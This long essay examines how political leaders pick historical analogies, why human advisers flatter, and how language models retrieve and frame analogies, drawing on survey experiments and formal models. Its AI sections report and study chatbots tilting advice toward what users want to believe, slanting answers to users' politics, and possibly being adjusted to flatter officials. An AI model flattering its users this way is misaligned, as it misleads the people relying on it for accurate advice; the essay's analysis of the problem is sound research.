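In October 1962 John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His brother Robert had no doubt that he would have ordered an air strike followed by an invasion if he had been forced to respond within 48 hours, according to Allison's *50 Years After Cuban Missile Crisis*, which draws on Robert Kennedy's papers. Munich was the analogy that would have suited that choice. Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told Kennedy on 19 October that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich, but Kennedy chose the blockade.

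Kennedy's admirers remember his analogy with the outbreak of the First World War. He had been impressed by *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the European powers went to war in 1914. In *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy recalled the president saying that he would not follow a course that let anyone write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*. The comparison was uncomfortable for someone who had first leaned towards an attack, because it implied that the greatest danger might come from his own side's miscalculation and that firmness could make matters worse.

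The remark is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from the last weekend of the crisis, several days after Kennedy had announced the blockade, so it can't show that the comparison with 1914 turned him against an air strike. Robert Kennedy was preparing to run for president when he produced the memoir, and recordings of the meetings show that accounts like his exaggerate his role. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, repeated the comparison at a reunion in 1987, as Library of America relates, but he too was a loyal colleague speaking long afterwards. The comparison was also partly flattering, since it let Kennedy be the statesman who avoided the blunder.

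In public, Kennedy used the other analogy to explain his firmness. In his televised address of 22 October, he said that the 1930s had taught a clear lesson about letting aggression go unchecked. If Robert Kennedy's account is even roughly right, a different past event was making the president cautious in private, and a historian who had only the speech would have misunderstood his thinking.

The missile crisis itself later became a flattering precedent. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the military historian Eliot Cohen argued that the confidence Kennedy's and Johnson's aides took from the crisis helped produce disastrous decisions, most notably in Vietnam.

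### Ideology and motivated reasoning

Mumford, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, argued that the use of analogies has changed since the September 2001 attacks. He added a seventh use, providing a rationale for an ideology, to the six in Khong's framework. In his account, a leader's worldview now determines which past events seem relevant. Bush divided the world into those with him and those with the terrorists, so in December 2001 he called the terrorists heirs to fascism and said that, like all fascists, they could not be appeased. Mumford thought that leaders who choose analogies this way will draw on a narrow range of cases that reflect their own fears and hopes, and so lose the main benefit of studying history, which is that it might change their minds.

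He also applied the charge beyond Bush's side. Opponents of the Iraq war compared it to Vietnam to discredit it, and people who expected democracy to spread compared the Arab uprisings of 2011 to Eastern Europe in 1989.

It is plausible that leaders pick analogies that suit them, but Mumford's claim that this has become more common since 2001 is harder to accept. He does not count analogies before and after that date, and he gives Eden as an earlier example. He also had to rely mainly on speeches, memoirs and journalism, in which analogies from any period would look more like salesmanship than they would in the secret 1965 memoranda that Khong could read.

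One of the few private scenes he reports suggests the opposite. On the day after the attacks, Bush was frustrated that his advisers were all thinking of the Gulf War of 1991, a quick victory. His own comparison was with Vietnam, because he wanted Americans to expect a long struggle. The reporter Bob Woodward, who described the meeting, found that others were thinking of Vietnam too but drew different lessons from it. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, worried about fighting without a coherent plan, while the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, wanted to bomb without pauses because pauses reminded him of Vietnam.

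Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for reasoning towards a conclusion one wants. *Another Munich crisis?* (2025), an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian defence institute, argues that analogies are not especially prone to this, but that the people who use them are typically "already motivated reasoners". If so, a leader who couldn't invoke Munich would defend the same policy with intelligence reports or economic forecasts. The article doesn't test this, but the Suez record is compatible with it, since Eden had arguments about oil and prestige before he pressed the comparison with Mussolini.

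### What an analogy does for an audience

Leaders have a good reason to use analogies in public whether or not they believe them. The political scientists Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, ran three survey experiments on a total of 4,444 Americans. A revised version appeared online in December 2025 as *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action*. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 and what the president had decided to do. Some of them also read an analogy with which the president explained the decision:

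| Crisis | President's decision | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | A strong military response | Munich |
| China builds a base in Panama | A naval blockade | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Mass killing of the Rohingya in Myanmar | Military intervention | The Bosnian War |
| Nuclear crisis with Iran | A limited strike, without regime change | Vietnam, or the American war in the Philippines |

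On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. The effect held among Democrats and Republicans, and among hawks and doves. The two analogies in the Iran crisis had no clear effect. Blair and colleagues suggest this is because they only counted against regime change and did not directly support the strike the president had ordered. Audiences may therefore respond most to analogies that endorse the chosen policy, which are also the ones a self-serving leader would pick.

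Analogies raised favourable views of the president's competence, intelligence and knowledge of history by 14.2 points, compared with 7.8 points for the belief that the policy would succeed. So citing history can make a leader look thoughtful even if the audience isn't fully convinced by the comparison.

Most of these comparisons were with a president who gave no reason, which is an easy standard to beat. The third experiment used the Taiwan crisis again and added presidents who relied on their gut feeling or on experts from the Defense and State Departments. Citing Munich was more persuasive than citing gut feeling, but the researchers could not distinguish its effect from that of citing experts. However, a president can cite experts only if they agree with the president's decision. A president whose departments all advise against a war can still cite Munich, and may be about as persuasive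 as one with expert support.

Real audiences may be harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments, who heard no rival to the president's analogy and had no settled opinion about the hypothetical crisis. *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (Menon, Abramson and colleagues, 2025) tested analogies used during a real war. After Russia's invasion in 2022, the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, spoke to foreign audiences about their own histories. People in four countries read excerpts from these speeches, which recalled the Second World War for the British, Pearl Harbor and the September 2001 attacks for Americans, and the Holocaust for Germans and Israelis. The excerpts stirred the expected emotions in all four countries, but they increased support for helping Ukraine only in Israel, where people thought their government was doing too little.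 As a foreign leader asking for aid, Zelensky probably had a harder task than a president explaining a decision to their own public.

These studies tested ordinary citizens, so they are suited to studying how a leader's audience will react, but they provide little evidence of how leaders themselves reason. Blair and colleagues expect officials to respond much as the public does, because earlier research found that experimental effects usually hold for elites too, but they have not tested this.

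### How strong the evidence for self-serving selection is

The case that leaders pick the analogies that suit them is strongest for what they say in public. Zelensky compared the same war to different past events depending on his audience. He could have meant every comparison sincerely, but he was clearly choosing them for effect. Eden's messages suggest that he did the same, and the American experiments show why a leader would.

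There is much less evidence that leaders' wishes affect which analogies they think of. To show this, a researcher would need to know what the leader already wanted, which past events he or she could have thought of, and that there was no good reason to overlook the unwelcome ones. For Suez, only the first is reasonably clear. Eden's choice of the 1930s is weak evidence by itself, because nearly every British politician of his generation used that decade as an analogy. Churchill had used it against Eden's own agreement, and Gaitskell used it while opposing an attack. Bush's thoughts of Vietnam, and perhaps Kennedy's of 1914, count against the idea that leaders think only of comfortable cases.

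Researchers know even less about how often any of this happens, since most have studied only a few famous crises. *Historical analogies, traumatic past and responses to the war in Ukraine* (Kalhousová, Finkel and Kocián, 2024) instead examines the full range of analogies that Polish, Czech and German politicians used to justify their responses to the Russian invasion. The politicians drew on many different analogies, and no single one dominated. With that many precedents available, a politician can usually find one that supports the policy they prefer. But the study covers only the justifications politicians gave, so it cannot show which precedents came to mind first.

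## Why human advisers tell leaders what they want to hear

Leaders who settle on a flattering analogy usually have advisers who know enough to correct them. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of why advisers so often agree instead. The models show what an adviser gains by agreeing and what the leader loses, and one also shows why a leader may be right to keep a biased adviser. None of them is about analogies, and several describe companies.

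### Guessing what the boss thinks

*A Theory of "Yes Men"*, by the economist Canice Prendergast (1993), starts from a problem many employers have. A boss wants a worker to investigate something carefully, but can't see how hard the worker tries and may never learn the right answer. The boss can only compare the worker's report with his or her own impression and reward reports that come close. This encourages effort because both people are estimating the same thing, so a careful estimate is more likely than a careless one to land near the boss's. But the worker can also get close by finding out what the boss thinks.

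Here is a simplified version, in notation similar to that of *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013), a later model of the same kind of problem. Suppose a prime minister wants to know $\eta$, the true number of months a military campaign would last.

1. The adviser studies the question and reaches an estimate, $\mu$, whose error has variance $v$. More work makes $v$ smaller.
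2. The prime minister has a private impression, $\eta_m$, which is the truth plus an error with variance $\sigma_m^2$.
3. The adviser picks up a hint of that impression, $s$, perhaps from a remark in a corridor. The hint is $\eta_m$ plus an error with variance $\sigma_s^2$.
4. The adviser reports a number, $r$, and the prime minister rewards the adviser if $r$ is within some distance $k$ of $\eta_m$.

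If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the adviser does best by reporting his or her best guess of the prime minister's impression:

$$r^* = (1-\lambda)\,\mu + \lambda s, \qquad \lambda = \frac{v+\sigma_m^2}{v+\sigma_m^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

An adviser who cared only about being right would also give the hint some weight, because the prime minister may know something, but that weight would be smaller, at $v/(v+\sigma_m^2+\sigma_s^2)$. The difference between the two weights, $\sigma_m^2/(v+\sigma_m^2+\sigma_s^2)$, measures how much the adviser distorts the report to match the prime minister's judgement, and it grows as that judgement gets worse.

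Suppose the adviser's work points to a war of 24 months, and the hint suggests that the prime minister expects 4. Let $v$ be 16, $\sigma_m^2$ be 64 and $\sigma_s^2$ be 20. An adviser trying to be right would give the hint a weight of 0.16 and report about 21 months. An adviser trying to match the prime minister would give it a weight of 0.8 and report 8. The prime minister may well take the second report as independent confirmation that the war will be short. In the same way, an adviser who has heard the prime minister mention 1938 may report that 1938 is the closest match.

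Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better not to tie pay to performance, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can make the worker both try hard and tell the truth. This may be right for firms, but it is hard to see how a president could use such a contract, because advisers in government work largely for access, influence and their next job, which no formula sets.

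In the blog post *Why Yes Men*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that Prendergast's model does not explain why bosses with yes-men typically make their opinions clear. Such bosses ought to hide their opinions until the last possible moment, because workers who already know what the boss thinks have little reason to investigate. Hanson suggested that bosses may want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Even chief executives have to impress investors and customers. A head of government has to impress voters, a party and allies, all of whom may find a united cabinet reassuring. Some leaders may therefore want agreement even if it makes the advice less accurate.

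Leaders may also share what they think simply to save their staff from repeating work. De Bettignies and Zabojnik considered a worker who benefits only if the final estimate is close to the truth, and so has no reason to flatter. They found that sharing information can still do harm, because the worker may rely on it and investigate less. The manager then approves the worker's report more readily, even though it contains less independent information. Workers also investigate less if they suspect that the manager knows something, even if the manager claims not to. A president who sincerely asks for fresh thinking may get less of it because staff assume the president has already seen the intelligence.

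Ambition can make advisers more likely to tell leaders what they want to hear. According to Nyman and Cummins, in *Information Management in Rank-Order Tournaments*, employees competing for promotion become yes-men when their supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little information arrives later. Foreign crises often meet both conditions, since leaders may already have strong opinions and nobody finds out what the rejected option would have led to.

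Even advisers who want almost exactly what the leader wants may shade their recommendations. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), the adviser and the principal have the same preferences, except that the adviser ignores how much the principal values doing nothing. When doing nothing is moderately attractive, the adviser favours the project that looks better on its face, even if another would be better for both. An aide who fears that the prime minister will abandon an ally might therefore bring up Munich, which the prime minister will recognise, instead of an obscure case that fits better.

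All of these results are deduced from assumptions, not measured in real advisers. The record of 1965 is mixed. Bundy and McNamara kept their doubts from Johnson for a while, as yes-men would, but then spoke up, and Ball was still dissenting in 1966.

### When a biased adviser is worth having

An adviser who nearly always agrees with a leader can still be informative when he or she objects. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in *The value of biased information* (1985) that a rational leader may therefore do well to consult advisers who share the leader's bias. This holds even if biased advice is no easier to get and no more pleasant to hear than other advice.

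Suppose a leader thinks there is a 60% chance that a plan is good. One adviser likes plans of this kind, and endorses every good one and 90% of bad ones. If this adviser says yes, the chance that the plan is good rises only slightly:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.625$$

But if the adviser says no, the plan must be bad, because this adviser never rejects a good one. Here is how that compares with an adviser who agrees with everything, and with a neutral one who judges good and bad plans correctly 70% of the time:

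| Adviser | Says yes | Chance the plan is good after a yes | Chance the plan is good after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | 100% of the time | 60% | Never says no |
| Biased | 96% of the time | 62.5% | 0% |
| Neutral | 54% of the time | 78% | 39% |

Which adviser is most useful depends on how strongly the leader favours the plan. If the leader thinks abandoning a good plan would be twice as serious a mistake as carrying out a bad one, the leader will go ahead unless the chance that the plan is good falls below one in three. The neutral adviser's objection lowers that chance only to 39%, so the leader would go ahead whatever that adviser said. The biased adviser's objection would lower it enough to stop the plan.

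If the leader thinks stopping a good plan is as serious a mistake as approving a bad one, the neutral adviser is better. In 100 such decisions, the neutral adviser would on average stop 28 bad plans and 18 good ones, a net gain of 10. The biased adviser would stop only 4 bad ones.

Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy and thought that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser would matter most to leaders held accountable for their mistakes. On this reasoning, Johnson would have learned more from an objection by Rusk than from another by Ball, who had opposed sending troops since 1961. But the advisers in the example above say only yes or no, whereas Ball gave reasons, which Johnson could have checked whatever he thought of Ball's bias. Similarly, a leader who tells an official to argue the other side knows the official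 will object, but can still check the official's reasons, which may be new to the leader.

Calvert's argument is also fragile, because a biased adviser's objection is decisive only if the leader can rule out other motives for it. Suppose the adviser sometimes objects for unrelated reasons, such as rivalry with the minister who proposed the plan, and so rejects 5% of good plans. After an objection, the plan still has a 43% chance of being good, and the leader who requires only a one-in-three chance would go ahead.

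### Loyalty, competence and saboteurs

Dictators have particular reason to worry about their advisers' motives. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked why dictators so often surround themselves with mediocre people. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes their work as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

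In Egorov and Sonin's model, a vizier, or chief minister, may get a chance to join a plot against the dictator. A competent vizier can tell which plots are likely to succeed and join only those. An incompetent vizier cannot tell, and has good reason to stay loyal because joining a plot that fails is usually fatal. Dictators therefore sacrifice competence for loyalty, especially if they are weak. They also cannot credibly promise to spare a vizier who plotted and failed, which Egorov and Sonin argued is one reason democracies generally have more talented people in government.

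Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, modelled subordinates who choose how loyal to be and whose loyalty determines the dictator's chance of survival. The paper gives a second reason to distrust able people, who tend to have better prospects if the regime falls.

In these models, loyalty means not betraying the ruler, which is different from agreeing with them. A loyal vizier could tell the ruler in private that a war would be lost. But rulers cannot observe loyalty directly, and may take agreement as a sign of it. Elected leaders need not fear a coup by their ministers, but ministers can leak, resign or run for the leadership, and the ablest are often best placed to do so.

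A leader who excludes a loyal adviser may be trying to get better information. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, considered a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. If the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may exclude the aligned one, because this keeps the informed one truthful. The leader replaces the informed adviser only if the bias grows further.

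Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that presidents have good reasons to distrust dissent, drawing on a book about Joe Biden's decline and another about Donald Trump's first term. Presidents are often surrounded by people who would like to sabotage them, for instance to give another faction more power, so they have to look out for these people and discourage disloyalty. Presidents also reach office through a long run of victories, which probably took a lot of luck but also required confidence and a willingness to double down on what had worked before. Roger thought a president could stay open to new facts but would struggle to judge how seriously to take dissent when the facts are not clear-cut. This made him more pessimistic about how useful very advanced AI advisers would be.

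Roger's evidence is thin, since both books are, as he acknowledged, hostile to their subjects. But the argument about saboteurs fits the numbers above, where a small chance that an adviser would reject a good plan was enough to make the objection worth ignoring. The argument about past success is also plausible as an account of a mistake presidents are likely to make, but it doesn't show that their confidence is justified. Presidents have probably heard many times that they could not win, and they were right to ignore it. Plenty of other candidates ignored the same warning and lost, but presidents didn't experience those losses themselves.

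### Egorov and Sonin on AI advice

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026), a later paper by Egorov and Sonin, models a chatbot that has more information than its user about a fact relevant to the user's choice. The chatbot's objective includes both accuracy and the user's perceived welfare, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

Naive users mistake this accommodation for information. Sophisticated users expect it and correct for the predictable part, but they still learn less than they would from an accurate adviser. For example, if an AI that rates plans by their chance of success added 20 points to every rating, a user who knew this could subtract them. But if it gave 70% to plans that deserved 30% and 75% to plans that deserved 90%, only five points would separate the bad plans from the good ones, and even small errors in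 the ratings would hide the difference. In Egorov and Sonin's model, users' sophistication helps them interpret the AI's messages but can also make those messages worse.

The AI distorts its advice least when users already believe what they would like to believe, because it has little to gain by changing their minds. The distortion is greatest when users' beliefs differ from what they would like to believe. *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), a summary in a business school's magazine, quotes Egorov as saying that the real problem is people who are "torn between what they think is right and what they prefer to be right".

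The users in question are citizens seeking political advice, but heads of government also want certain things to be true. Eden wanted to get rid of Nasser and believed it was necessary. By this reasoning, an AI would have distorted its advice to him less than its advice to a leader who wanted a war but doubted it could be won. This is worrying because advice is more likely to change the doubting leader's decision.

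Other parts of the model apply less well to leaders. The model assumes that the AI knows more than its user, which is reasonable for someone asking about tax policy, but a president has intelligence reports that a public chatbot has never seen. Better-informed people get less tilted advice in the model, but this may not help a president who has to keep the information secret from the chatbot. A leader may also start a war because of a comforting but false belief, while a citizen loses little by holding one, since one vote rarely decides an election.

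Some early evidence suggests that chatbots slant their answers towards ordinary users' politics. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers asked 160 Americans to put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterm elections, twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which is a very small shift. The analysis is preliminary. The model almost never told anyone how to vote, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The participants had not told the chatbot their politics for the study, so a leader might get slanted advice without stating a political leaning in the question.

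Egorov and Sonin also proposed varying users' stated preferences and prior beliefs separately, to measure how far an AI's advice responds to the facts. A government could use this to improve the paired test. Besides giving an adviser the same crisis with opposite leanings, it could compare the adviser's answers to two leaders who both want to intervene, one who doubts intervention would work and one who is confident it would.

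### The courtier and the machine

An AI adviser does not need a promotion and cannot join a plot against the leader, so it lacks most of the motives that these models attribute to people. But it can still tell leaders what they want to hear if its training rewarded agreement. When the people who rate answers for that training don't know which answer is right, they are likely to rely partly on what they already think, as the boss does in Prendergast's model. Unlike that boss, they are not the person being advised, so the AI learns what tends to please people in general and has to infer what would please a particular leader from the leader's words or from a memory of past conversations.

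A leader can hide an opinion more easily from an AI adviser than from human ones, as the boss in Prendergast's model should. Ministers who have worked with a prime minister for years know roughly what he or she thinks. With an AI adviser, the prime minister can start a new conversation with the memory off and describe the crisis without mentioning a preference, or ask an aide to do it. The description may still reveal the preference, and so may the prime minister's name, if the model was trained on years of his or her speeches.

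The company that makes the model has its own interests, including government contracts and favourable regulation. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the White House has pressed AI companies to bring their products closer to conservative beliefs. This pressure concerns what chatbots tell everyone, and it does not show that any company has adjusted a model to flatter a president. But a company could do so for every official who uses the system with one change to the model's instructions, whereas a president who wants compliant ministers has to find and appoint them one at a time.

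Leaders may suspect an AI adviser less than they suspect a minister, who might want their job. If so, they might take its objections more seriously. But a leader who thinks the company that made the AI is politically hostile has much the same reason to dismiss its objections as a leader who suspects a human adviser of sabotage.

The leader can also keep asking. A minister who has said no five times is awkward to ask again, and may resign, as Nutting did over Suez. An AI model can't resign, and the leader can reword the question, start a new conversation or try a competitor's product. Suppose a chatbot behaves like the biased adviser, endorsing every good plan and 90% of bad ones, and its answers vary independently from one attempt to the next. A leader who asks once more after every no will get a yes for 99% of bad plans. A yes then raises the chance that the plan is good from 60% to only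 60.2%, and the leader is left with a no for just 1% of bad plans instead of 10%.

A leader who wanted to find a plan's flaws could instead ask the chatbot ten times and treat any objection as a warning. If the answers were independent, this would catch about 65% of bad plans, compared with 10% from asking once. The true gain would be smaller because one model has the same blind spots each time. If the chatbot also rejected 5% of good plans at random, ten attempts would produce at least one objection to 40% of good plans, so the leader would have to read the objections and not just count them.

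## How language models find and choose historical analogies

An AI adviser can give a prime minister a slanted analogy even though it has no career to protect. Its answer depends on how the prime minister describes the crisis, which past events the model considers, which of their features it compares and which event it picks. In *Past Meets Present*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied this process directly by giving a language model the name and a description of an event and asking for a past event with a similar background, course and outcome. For the Covid-19 pandemic, the expected answer was the influenza pandemic of 1918.

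The researchers, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, used two sets of events. Twenty had a well-known analogy that newspapers, historians or politicians had already proposed. A model could simply have memorised those, so the researchers added 160 events with no accepted analogy, mostly from war, politics, and culture and society. They compared six ways of finding a match:

- Direct retrieval: a program turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the closest event from a fixed collection.
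- Two-stage retrieval: the program finds the ten closest events in the collection, and the language model chooses among them.
- Direct generation: the model names an event from memory.
- Two-stage generation: the model names ten events, the program checks on Wikipedia that they are real, and the model chooses one.
- Generation with summarising: this works the same way, except that the model first reduces every event to one sentence each on its topic, background, process and result.
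- Self-reflection: the model proposes five events, and the same model in a second role assesses them. If none is suitable, it explains in a sentence what is wrong and the search starts again.

The main tests used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. Current models are far more capable, so the study is now more useful for showing where the search can go wrong than for its scores.

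### The wording of the question

Li and colleagues also took several controversial events, wrote descriptions of each from opposing viewpoints, and had GPT-3.5 find an analogy for each description by self-reflection. They published three examples:

| Event | Sympathetic description | Analogy | Critical description | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitol riot, January 2021 | Trump supporters who felt unheard protested against election fraud and wanted to defend the Constitution | Storming of the Bastille | Trump supporters broke in, threatened officials and tried to overturn a legitimate election | Reichstag fire |
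| Toppling of statues, 2020 | Protesters targeted symbols of racial oppression | Civil rights movement | Protesters damaged public property and risked erasing history | China's Cultural Revolution, or iconoclasm |
| Edward Snowden's leaks, 2013 | Snowden exposed unjust surveillance to defend civil liberties | Pentagon Papers | Snowden betrayed his country and endangered its security | Pentagon Papers |

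The Bastille was the royal fortress in Paris that a crowd captured in 1789, and the French celebrate its fall as the start of their revolution. The Reichstag fire was an arson attack on the German parliament in 1933, which the Nazis used to justify suspending civil liberties. So the same riot resembled either a founding moment of freedom or a step towards dictatorship, depending on who described it.

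The two descriptions of the riot disagree about facts, including whether the election was legitimate, so a model that accepted each as true could reasonably choose different historical events without being sycophantic. The same could happen when a prime minister describes only the neighbour's threats.

The Reichstag fire is also a weak structural match for the description that led GPT-3.5 to choose it. Both events involved an attack on a parliament, but in 1933 the damage to democracy came from what the government did afterwards, and the critical description includes nothing like that. The riot in Paris on 6 February 1934, when a crowd that included far-right leagues tried to reach the French parliament, might have been closer. GPT-3.5 seems to have picked a famous event that involved the same kind of building and carried a similar moral tone.

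Both descriptions of Snowden's leaks drew the same analogy, the Pentagon Papers, perhaps because that case was just as divisive. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War, and some Americans considered him a hero and others a traitor. An analogy that stays the same when the description changes is therefore not necessarily neutral. The people describing Snowden could each have taken the Pentagon Papers as support, much as hawks and doves both cite Vietnam.

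Three examples can't show how often wording changes the analogy. The researchers chose the events and wrote the descriptions to conflict sharply, and they used a model that is now very old. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on 2026 models. A paired test on enough crises could measure how often the analogy changes.

The closest recent evidence concerns political positions. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about contentious issues, including the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. In one experiment they changed only the loaded terms in a question, such as replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". The seven models with downloadable weights switched sides in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 4.2% for the three closed models. When the closed models had to choose from fixed options, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs,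 while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. When the closed models answered in their own words, as they would for a leader, the average was only 1.2%.

Assumptions affected those free answers more than vocabulary did. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues built opposing premises into a question, the closed models' free answers shifted by 0.7 to 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Part of this shift may only mean that the models discussed the premise they were given. But a prime minister who asks how to respond to "another Munich" also supplies a premise, so there is reason to expect the question to influence the reply. None of the three closed models is its maker's strongest, and a stronger one might shift less.

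However, accuracy doesn't seem to guarantee consistency. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions in law, medicine, finance and simulated robotics, varying how it framed each question while keeping the facts the same. Models that scored well on each version separately could still give different answers across versions.

A leader may slant a question without meaning to. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of people looking for information with tools that included Google and ChatGPT. People's beliefs influenced their search terms, and the narrow results then limited how far they changed their minds. According to Scientific American, generally fewer than 10% of participants knowingly chose terms that reflected their beliefs. The participants were not heads of government, but holding high office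 does not obviously prevent the effect. A leader's staff could write a more neutral description, but they might instead write the version they think the leader believes, like the worker in Prendergast's model who tries to work out what the boss thinks instead of studying the problem.

### The list of past cases

In *Past Meets Present*, models that named events from memory generally found better analogies, by the researchers' scoring method, than models that searched a fixed collection. The researchers suggested that this was because no finite collection can cover all of history. But the models that worked from memory tended to list events that involved the same countries or people as the original event, even if the underlying pattern was different. Li and colleagues called this bias stereotyping.

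Stereotyped lists of analogies are another result of relying on surface similarity. If the prime minister's neighbour is Russia, the model may list earlier Russian invasions and overlook a crisis in South America with the same causes. A long list helps little if most of its examples come from one region. Self-reflection produced the least stereotyped lists, and repeated rounds reduced stereotyping further, though the researchers measured it only by counting shared words.

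A system's designers may also deliberately limit the analogies a model can choose from. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library has a life-size digital Roosevelt that answers visitors' questions about modern life with episodes from his own. *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model picks a theme that would have made sense in Roosevelt's time, selects one of 108 stories prepared by curators, and writes a short note on why the story is relevant. When asked about social media, the digital Roosevelt talks about using the newspapers and the presidency to address the public directly. The system also avoids stories it has told recently, so a visitor may get one that fits less well.

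This is harmless in a museum, where visitors know they are talking to Roosevelt. A foreign ministry might reasonably build a similar system from its own archive because it trusts those records. Its leader would then hear only about crises the ministry took part in, told from its point of view, and might not realise that the comparison came from such a narrow selection.

The information recorded about each case in the list can matter as much as the choice of cases. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, using refund requests and insurance claims. They chose requests on which a model wavered and showed it three similar past cases, each with its facts and a supposed decision. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game that had lost an advertised feature. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not approve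 the refund in any of six attempts when the past cases were labelled "deny". When the researchers changed the labels to "approve" and kept the facts the same, the model approved it every time.

Across 65 borderline requests under real companies' and agencies' policies, changing the decisions recorded for past cases raised approvals by about 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were recorded, DeepSeek approved the new request about 26 points less often if the past cases clearly deserved approval than if they clearly deserved refusal. This may be because the new request looked weaker beside the stronger cases.

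Governments also attach verdicts to past crises, such as "the blockade worked" or "appeasement failed", some of which historians dispute. A system that stored its cases with these verdicts might pass them on to the leader as if they were evidence. The contrast effect could work against a leader who wants to fight, because troops massing on a border may look minor beside three full-scale invasions.

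The effect would probably be smaller in foreign policy than in refunds. The past cases in the main experiments matched the request except for a few details, and historical events don't resemble each other that closely. When Yao and colleagues used cases based on a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 43 points to 9. The facts still had an effect of 22 points.

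### The features that count as similar

To compare the six methods, Li and colleagues needed a way to score an analogy that had no accepted answer. They had GPT-4 summarise both events under the four headings of topic, background, process and result, and used this formula:

$$\text{Score}=\sum_d w_d\,A_d\,\max(0.35-L_d,\,0)$$

Here $d$ stands for each heading in turn. $A_d$ is GPT-4's rating, from 1 to 4, of how alike the two events are in general terms. $L_d$ is the literal overlap between the two summaries: the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across them, ignoring words such as "the". The weights $w_d$ are 0.5 for topic, 1 for background, 2 for process and 2 for result.

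The formula gives higher scores to events that are alike in general but described in different words. Suppose one candidate for the border crisis gets the top rating of 4 for its process but shares a quarter of its words with the prime minister's account. It scores $2\times4\times(0.35-0.25)=0.8$ for process. Another candidate is rated only 3 but shares just a tenth of its words, so it scores $2\times3\times(0.35-0.10)=1.5$, nearly twice as much, even though its process is less similar.

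The formula discourages matches that rest on a shared country or name, but those details are sometimes the best evidence a leader has. If the neighbour seized another province five years ago and broke a promise to stop there, that episode is better evidence of its motives than Munich is. The formula would penalise the episode because its description contains the same names of people and places.

The heavy weight on results is a bigger problem during a crisis, because the crisis has no result yet. The researchers could summarise the results of the events they used because those events were over, but a prime minister can supply only a prediction, and often wants the analogy to provide that prediction. If the prime minister writes that the neighbour will take the whole country, 1938 will match well, and the match will seem to confirm the prediction.

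GPT-4's ratings also don't measure whether the same causes were at work in two events, which is the similarity that matters most. Its instructions were to rate whether two descriptions had the same topic and a similar general situation. Both 1938 and July 1914 could get high ratings because in each crisis a great power threatened a smaller state and others had to decide how to respond, yet leaders usually draw nearly opposite lessons from them.

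The researchers checked the formula against human judgement by having three history undergraduates rank four analogies for each of the 20 well-known events. The formula's rankings correlated with theirs at about 0.73. But the researchers had chosen its weights to best match those same rankings, so agreement on new events would probably be lower.

Later work has looked at structure more carefully, though in short stories instead of wars. In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model break each story into events and replace each event with a more general description. "Johnny had too many projects", for example, became a "struggle". A separate program then lined up the two stories and scored how well they matched. The general descriptions consistently improved the matching, and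 the method did as well as or better than simply asking a language model.

A government could do the same with crises, but a person or a model would have to choose the general descriptions. Khojasteh and colleagues point out that the right description depends on the rest of the story, so a wedding anniversary after years of hardship might count as a success. In the border crisis, "the neighbour mobilised its army" could become "a threat", which suggests 1938, or "a precaution", which suggests 1914. Everyone involved may see this choice as a routine technical step.

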